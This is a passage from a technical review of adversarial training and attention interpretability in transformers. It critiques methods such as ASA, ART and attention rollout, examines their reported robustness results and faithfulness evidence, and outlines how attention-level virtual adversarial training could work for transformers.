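Random masking achieves 73% of ASA's gain on the first two tasks and 20% on WNUT-17, so even in BERT, much of the benefit can come from disturbing attention arbitrarily. This is consistent with the calculation for small noise, because random masking removed either 5% or 10% of the weights, which is a large change. FreeLB scores lower than ASA on these tasks but slightly higher on the sentence pairs of MultiNLI (85.3 against 85.0), so disturbing attention is not consistently better than disturbing the embeddings.

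Masking the highest attention weights helped least, and on WNUT-17 it did worse than ordinary training. If BERT's predictions depended most on its highest weights, masking them should have been close to the worst case, and the results should have been close to ASA's. These results suggest that a weight's size is a poor guide to its importance.

The method's stated purpose is also a problem for anyone who wants to interpret the weights. Wu and colleagues want to stop the network from relying on a few keywords, so ASA hides "smile" in "a smile on your face" and the network has to infer the sentiment from the other words. This encourages it to use evidence from several positions. Yet in the attention map they present, training seems to have narrowed the focus. For "it has all the excitement of eating oatmeal", the ordinary BERT attended to many words and got the sentiment wrong, while the one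 trained with ASA concentrated on "excitement", "eating" and "oatmeal" and got it right. The map shows one of the model's 144 heads, in layer 11. Wu and colleagues call their analysis limited, and they report no test of faithfulness or attention stability.

Wu and colleagues observed informally that BERT's attention maps hardly changed when FreeLB and a similar method called SMART disturbed the word embeddings during training. They consider this a drawback because the maps do not show what the disturbance did, though it would be an advantage for someone who wants stable heat maps. However, they give no measurements and do not compare the maps with those of an ordinary BERT under the same disturbance.

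### Penalising sensitivity without generating attacks

*ART* (Bouri, Erradi and Saoud, 2026) introduces the Attention-Regularized Transformer, which limits how strongly each attention layer's output can respond to its input, so training doesn't have to search for harmful disturbances.

Let $X$ contain the input vectors of a layer, and let $Z$ be the output of its attention, the weighted sums of value vectors. ART uses a table of upper bounds, the attention sensitivity tensor $A$, which satisfies

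$$\left|\frac{\partial Z_{if}}{\partial X_{jg}}\right| \le A_{ifjg}$$

for every permitted input. The entry $A_{ifjg}$ limits how fast feature $f$ of the output at word $i$ can change with feature $g$ of the input at word $j$. If an attacker changes the input by $\delta$, that output feature can therefore change by at most $\sum_{j,g} A_{ifjg}\,|\delta_{jg}|$.

The derivative itself has two parts:

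$$\frac{\partial Z_{if}}{\partial X_{jg}} = a_{ij}\,(W_V)_{gf} + \sum_m a_{im}\,(B_m - \bar B)\,V_{mf}, \qquad \bar B = \sum_l a_{il} B_l$$

The matrix $W_V$ produces the value vectors $V = XW_V$, and $B_m$ is the rate at which the score for word $m$ changes with $X_{jg}$. The first part is the effect of changing a value vector while the attention weights stay fixed. The second part is the effect of changing the attention weights. Like the gradient in Attention AT, it is a weight times a deviation from the weighted average.

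Bouri and colleagues bound this expression with interval arithmetic. They start from the lowest and highest value that each input feature can take, then work out the corresponding ranges for the queries, keys, scores, weights and finally the derivative. Adding up all the bounds in all the layers gives a penalty $\mathcal R$, and training minimises

$$(1-\lambda)\,\mathcal L + \lambda\,\mathcal R$$

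where $\mathcal L$ is the ordinary loss.

They tested BERT on IMDB with three programs that alter a review until the classifier gets it wrong. TextFooler replaces words with synonyms, BERT-Attack takes its replacements from a language model, and TextBugger also introduces typing errors. Each may change up to 40% of a text. The table shows accuracy in percent:

| Training of BERT | Unaltered reviews | TextFooler | BERT-Attack | TextBugger |
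|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.1 | 10.3 | 5.8 | 5.3 |
| TA-VAT (VAT on embeddings) | 93.0 | 28.0 | 19.2 | 22.8 |
| FreeLB++ (stronger version of FreeLB) | 93.2 | 45.3 | 40.6 | 36.6 |
| SMAAT | 92.2 | 77.9 | 60.8 | not reported |
| Text-CRS | 91.5 | 84.4 | not reported | not reported |
| ART | 91.9 | 85.3 | 72.9 | 78.3 |

ART improves accuracy under all three attacks far more than the methods that perturb embeddings, and it barely lowers accuracy on unaltered reviews. Its lead over Text-CRS is too small to be meaningful, since an accuracy of 85.3% on 1,000 attacked reviews has a standard error of 1.1 points. On QNLI, where the network classifies whether a sentence answers a question, ART raised accuracy under TextFooler from 5.8% to 64.5%, while the next-best method reached 27.6%.

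There are two reasons to be cautious about these numbers. First, when Bouri and colleagues varied $\lambda$, accuracy on unaltered IMDB reviews was between 99.6% and 99.9% at eight of nine settings, although no method in their main comparison exceeds 93.5%. They don't explain the difference, but they may have measured the higher accuracies on training reviews. Second, training is surprisingly fast. For a text of 256 tokens and vectors of 768 numbers, the tensor has about 39 billion entries per layer, yet one pass through the training data took 4.52 minutes with ART and 4.48 with ordinary training. The program must use a shortcut, so its penalty may not be the bound that the theory describes.

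Bouri and colleagues say that ART promotes stable attention patterns, but the tensor bounds the attention outputs, and they don't measure how far the weights move. If all the value vectors are equal, the weights can shift freely among the words without changing the output. The appendix on attention sensitivity doesn't show that the weights are stable either. It reports the summed bound for each layer of a vision transformer trained on CIFAR-10 images. In layer 6, for example, the sum falls from 833 to 0.041, which is expected because training penalises exactly this sum.

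A network could achieve that drop without changing its behaviour. Both parts of the derivative are proportional to $W_V$, so dividing $W_V$ by 20,000 and multiplying $W_O$ by 20,000 would divide the penalty by 20,000 but leave every attention weight and prediction unchanged. ART must have changed more than this, because accuracy under attack improved, but the smaller bound is not evidence that the weights became steadier.

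The same paper includes a proof of a certified radius, a distance within which no change to the input can alter the prediction. The proof assumes that the input affects the prediction only through the attention output, which ignores the residual connection. The proof also limits how much the predicted label's score can fall, but not how much another label's score can rise. If the label scores are 2 and 1 and each can change by 0.6, the fall is smaller than the margin of 1, but the scores can still become 1.4 and 1.6, which changes the prediction. Accuracy under actual attacks is therefore better evidence for ART than the certified radius.

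### Reading attention across layers and heads

Drawing one heat map for a transformer requires combining the attention weights from all its layers and heads. The simplest methods take their mean or maximum. Another method, rollout, follows attention through the layers. It averages each layer's weights with the identity matrix, to represent the residual connection, and multiplies the resulting matrices together.

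These methods can disagree even in a tiny network. Suppose a network with two layers, each with one head, reads a three-word text. In both layers, the third word attends only to the second and the second only to the first. The mean heat map for the third word puts all the attention on the second word. Rollout gives the three words 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25. The first word gets some weight because the second word's vector already contains information from it by the second layer.

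Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate Fidelity*, compared these heat maps with the effect of deleting text. They gave language models a passage and a yes-or-no question from BoolQ, removed one sentence at a time, and recorded the change in the log-odds of the answer. Five open models, from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, also let them read the attention on each sentence. They report agreement as $r^2$, the square of Pearson's correlation:

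| Comparison | Median $r^2$ |
|---|---|
| Mean attention in two models | 0.904 |
| Maximum attention in two models | 0.859 |
| Rollout in two models | 0.861 |
| Effect of deletion in two models | 0.399 |
| Mean attention in one model, effect of deletion in another | 0.005 |
| Rollout in one model, effect of deletion in another | 0.003 |

Different models thus distribute their attention in nearly the same way but often differ in which sentences affect the answer. The choice of method also matters, because rollout is almost unrelated to the other two methods, with an $r^2$ of at most 0.054. Mean and maximum attention correlate reasonably well with each other (0.67 to 0.96).

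This is a good example of attention that is stable but uninformative. Some of the agreement may come from features that have little to do with meaning. Longer sentences tend to get more attention in any model, and language models typically put a lot of attention on the first few tokens of a text, whatever they are. Chlenski and colleagues found that sentence length had little influence on the agreement between deletion effects, but they don't report checking this for attention.

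The values near zero probably make attention look less informative than it is, because deleting a sentence can raise or lower the log-odds, while attention is never negative. Suppose deleting four sentences changes the log-odds by 2, −2, 1 and −1, and their attention weights are 0.33, 0.33, 0.17 and 0.17. Attention correlates perfectly with the size of the effects, but its correlation with the signed effects is zero. Chlenski and colleagues' formula for attention uses the signed effects. Using their absolute size would be fairer and might raise the values considerably.

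Changing the attention inside a model avoids this problem. Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, added up to 2 to the attention scores of articles, prepositions and punctuation marks in all layers and heads. They expected these tokens to help a model keep track of earlier text. The largest addition raised attention to such a token five positions back by 16% in OPT-1.3B (from 0.0113 to 0.0131) and by 24% in LLaMA-3.2-1B (from 0.0112 to 0.0139). In both models, less than 0.3% of the total attention moved to each such token.

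The results were mostly null. GPT-2 and LLaMA-3.2-1B did not improve significantly at any distance. OPT-1.3B improved by 1.6 percentage points on average at distances of 10 to 30 tokens and got slightly worse beyond 40. LLaMA-3.2-3B got worse by up to 5 points, though only two seeds support that result. Dangal and Shakya conclude that average attention describes a computation but does not cause it.

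The experiment does not support so strong a conclusion. Adding 2 to a score multiplies its exponential by 7.4, so in a single softmax a rise of only 16% would mean that these words already had about 84% of the attention. Otherwise, something else in the network offset most of the change. Dangal and Shakya also confirmed the increase only at a distance of five tokens, and they do not define the outcome measure when describing the experiment. The results make it doubtful that a modest, uniform boost to such words helps, but they provide little evidence about whether redirecting attention to the words that matter for a particular answer would help.

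Dangal and Shakya also tested whether models could recall one of four facts, each with an invented name. OPT-1.3B ranked the right name first in 36% of trials at a distance of 10 tokens and in 84% at 80 tokens, although attention to a given position falls steeply with distance. This is some evidence against using average attention to measure what a model can retrieve, but the spacing between the facts changed too. They rely more on the comparison with LLaMA-3.2-1B, which reached only 58.5% at 80 tokens. LLaMA's attention falls more steeply than OPT's, so its attention would predict the lower score, though Dangal and Shakya say it predicts the opposite.

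Individual heads can still matter. According to the review of head interventions, suppressing selected heads can make a model produce fewer toxic texts, and removing others impairs specific abilities such as continuing a repeated pattern. But these experiments change or remove a head's whole output, including its value vectors, so they don't show that its largest attention weights mark the important words. Removing a head can also put the network in a state that didn't occur in training, so some of the impairment may come from that unfamiliar state rather than from the loss of what the head does.

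### What Attention VAT for transformers would need

The direct extension would disturb the scores of all layers and heads together. If $S$ stands for all the scores and $R^{(l,h)}$ for the disturbance in head $h$ of layer $l$, the search would be

$$\max_R\ \text{KL}\big(p(S)\,\|\,p(S+R)\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{l,h} \|R^{(l,h)}\|_F^2 \le \epsilon^2$$

where $p(S+R)$ is the prediction when the network adds each disturbance as it reaches that layer. Disturbing one head at a time would be too easy to resist, because the others could compensate. With a shared limit, the search can concentrate on the layers where the prediction is most vulnerable. Those are probably the early ones, since ASA masked more attention in the lower layers of BERT than in the upper ones.

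This would take much more computation than Attention VAT in a recurrent classifier, because a disturbance in a transformer's first layer changes the input to every later layer, so almost the whole network has to run again. One round of power iteration finds the right line for small disturbances when there are two labels, but the approximation is less exact for a language model, which chooses the next word from tens of thousands of possibilities. The method would also need a rule for combining the divergence at different positions. When Wu and colleagues continued BERT's training on Wikipedia, they used the positions of the hidden words and the marker at the start of the text.

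The loss would also have to discourage shortcuts. A transformer can inflate its scores by enlarging its queries and keys, so $\epsilon$ means little unless training keeps the queries and keys on a fixed scale. The KL term only keeps the prediction steady, so stable attention weights need a separate term, such as the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the weights before and after replacing a word with a synonym. That term should apply only when the prediction stays nearly the same, and it needs a safeguard against uniform attention.

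Attention stability is harder to measure in a transformer than in a recurrent classifier. Researchers can compare weights head by head when they change the input to a single network, but not when they compare networks trained from different random seeds, because the third head in one network has no particular connection to the third head in another. They would have to match heads by function or compare combined heat maps instead. Rollout and mean attention can produce very different maps, so researchers should report both.

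To test whether the weights explain more, researchers could delete words and measure the absolute change in the output. They could then compare these changes with two heat maps, one showing the weights alone and one showing each weight multiplied by the length of its value vector after $W_O$. They would also need to shuffle the attention within and across heads, to check whether training had only made the network insensitive to it. The essential controls are an ordinary network, one trained with random disturbances of the same size, and one trained with VAT on the embeddings, each run with several seeds.
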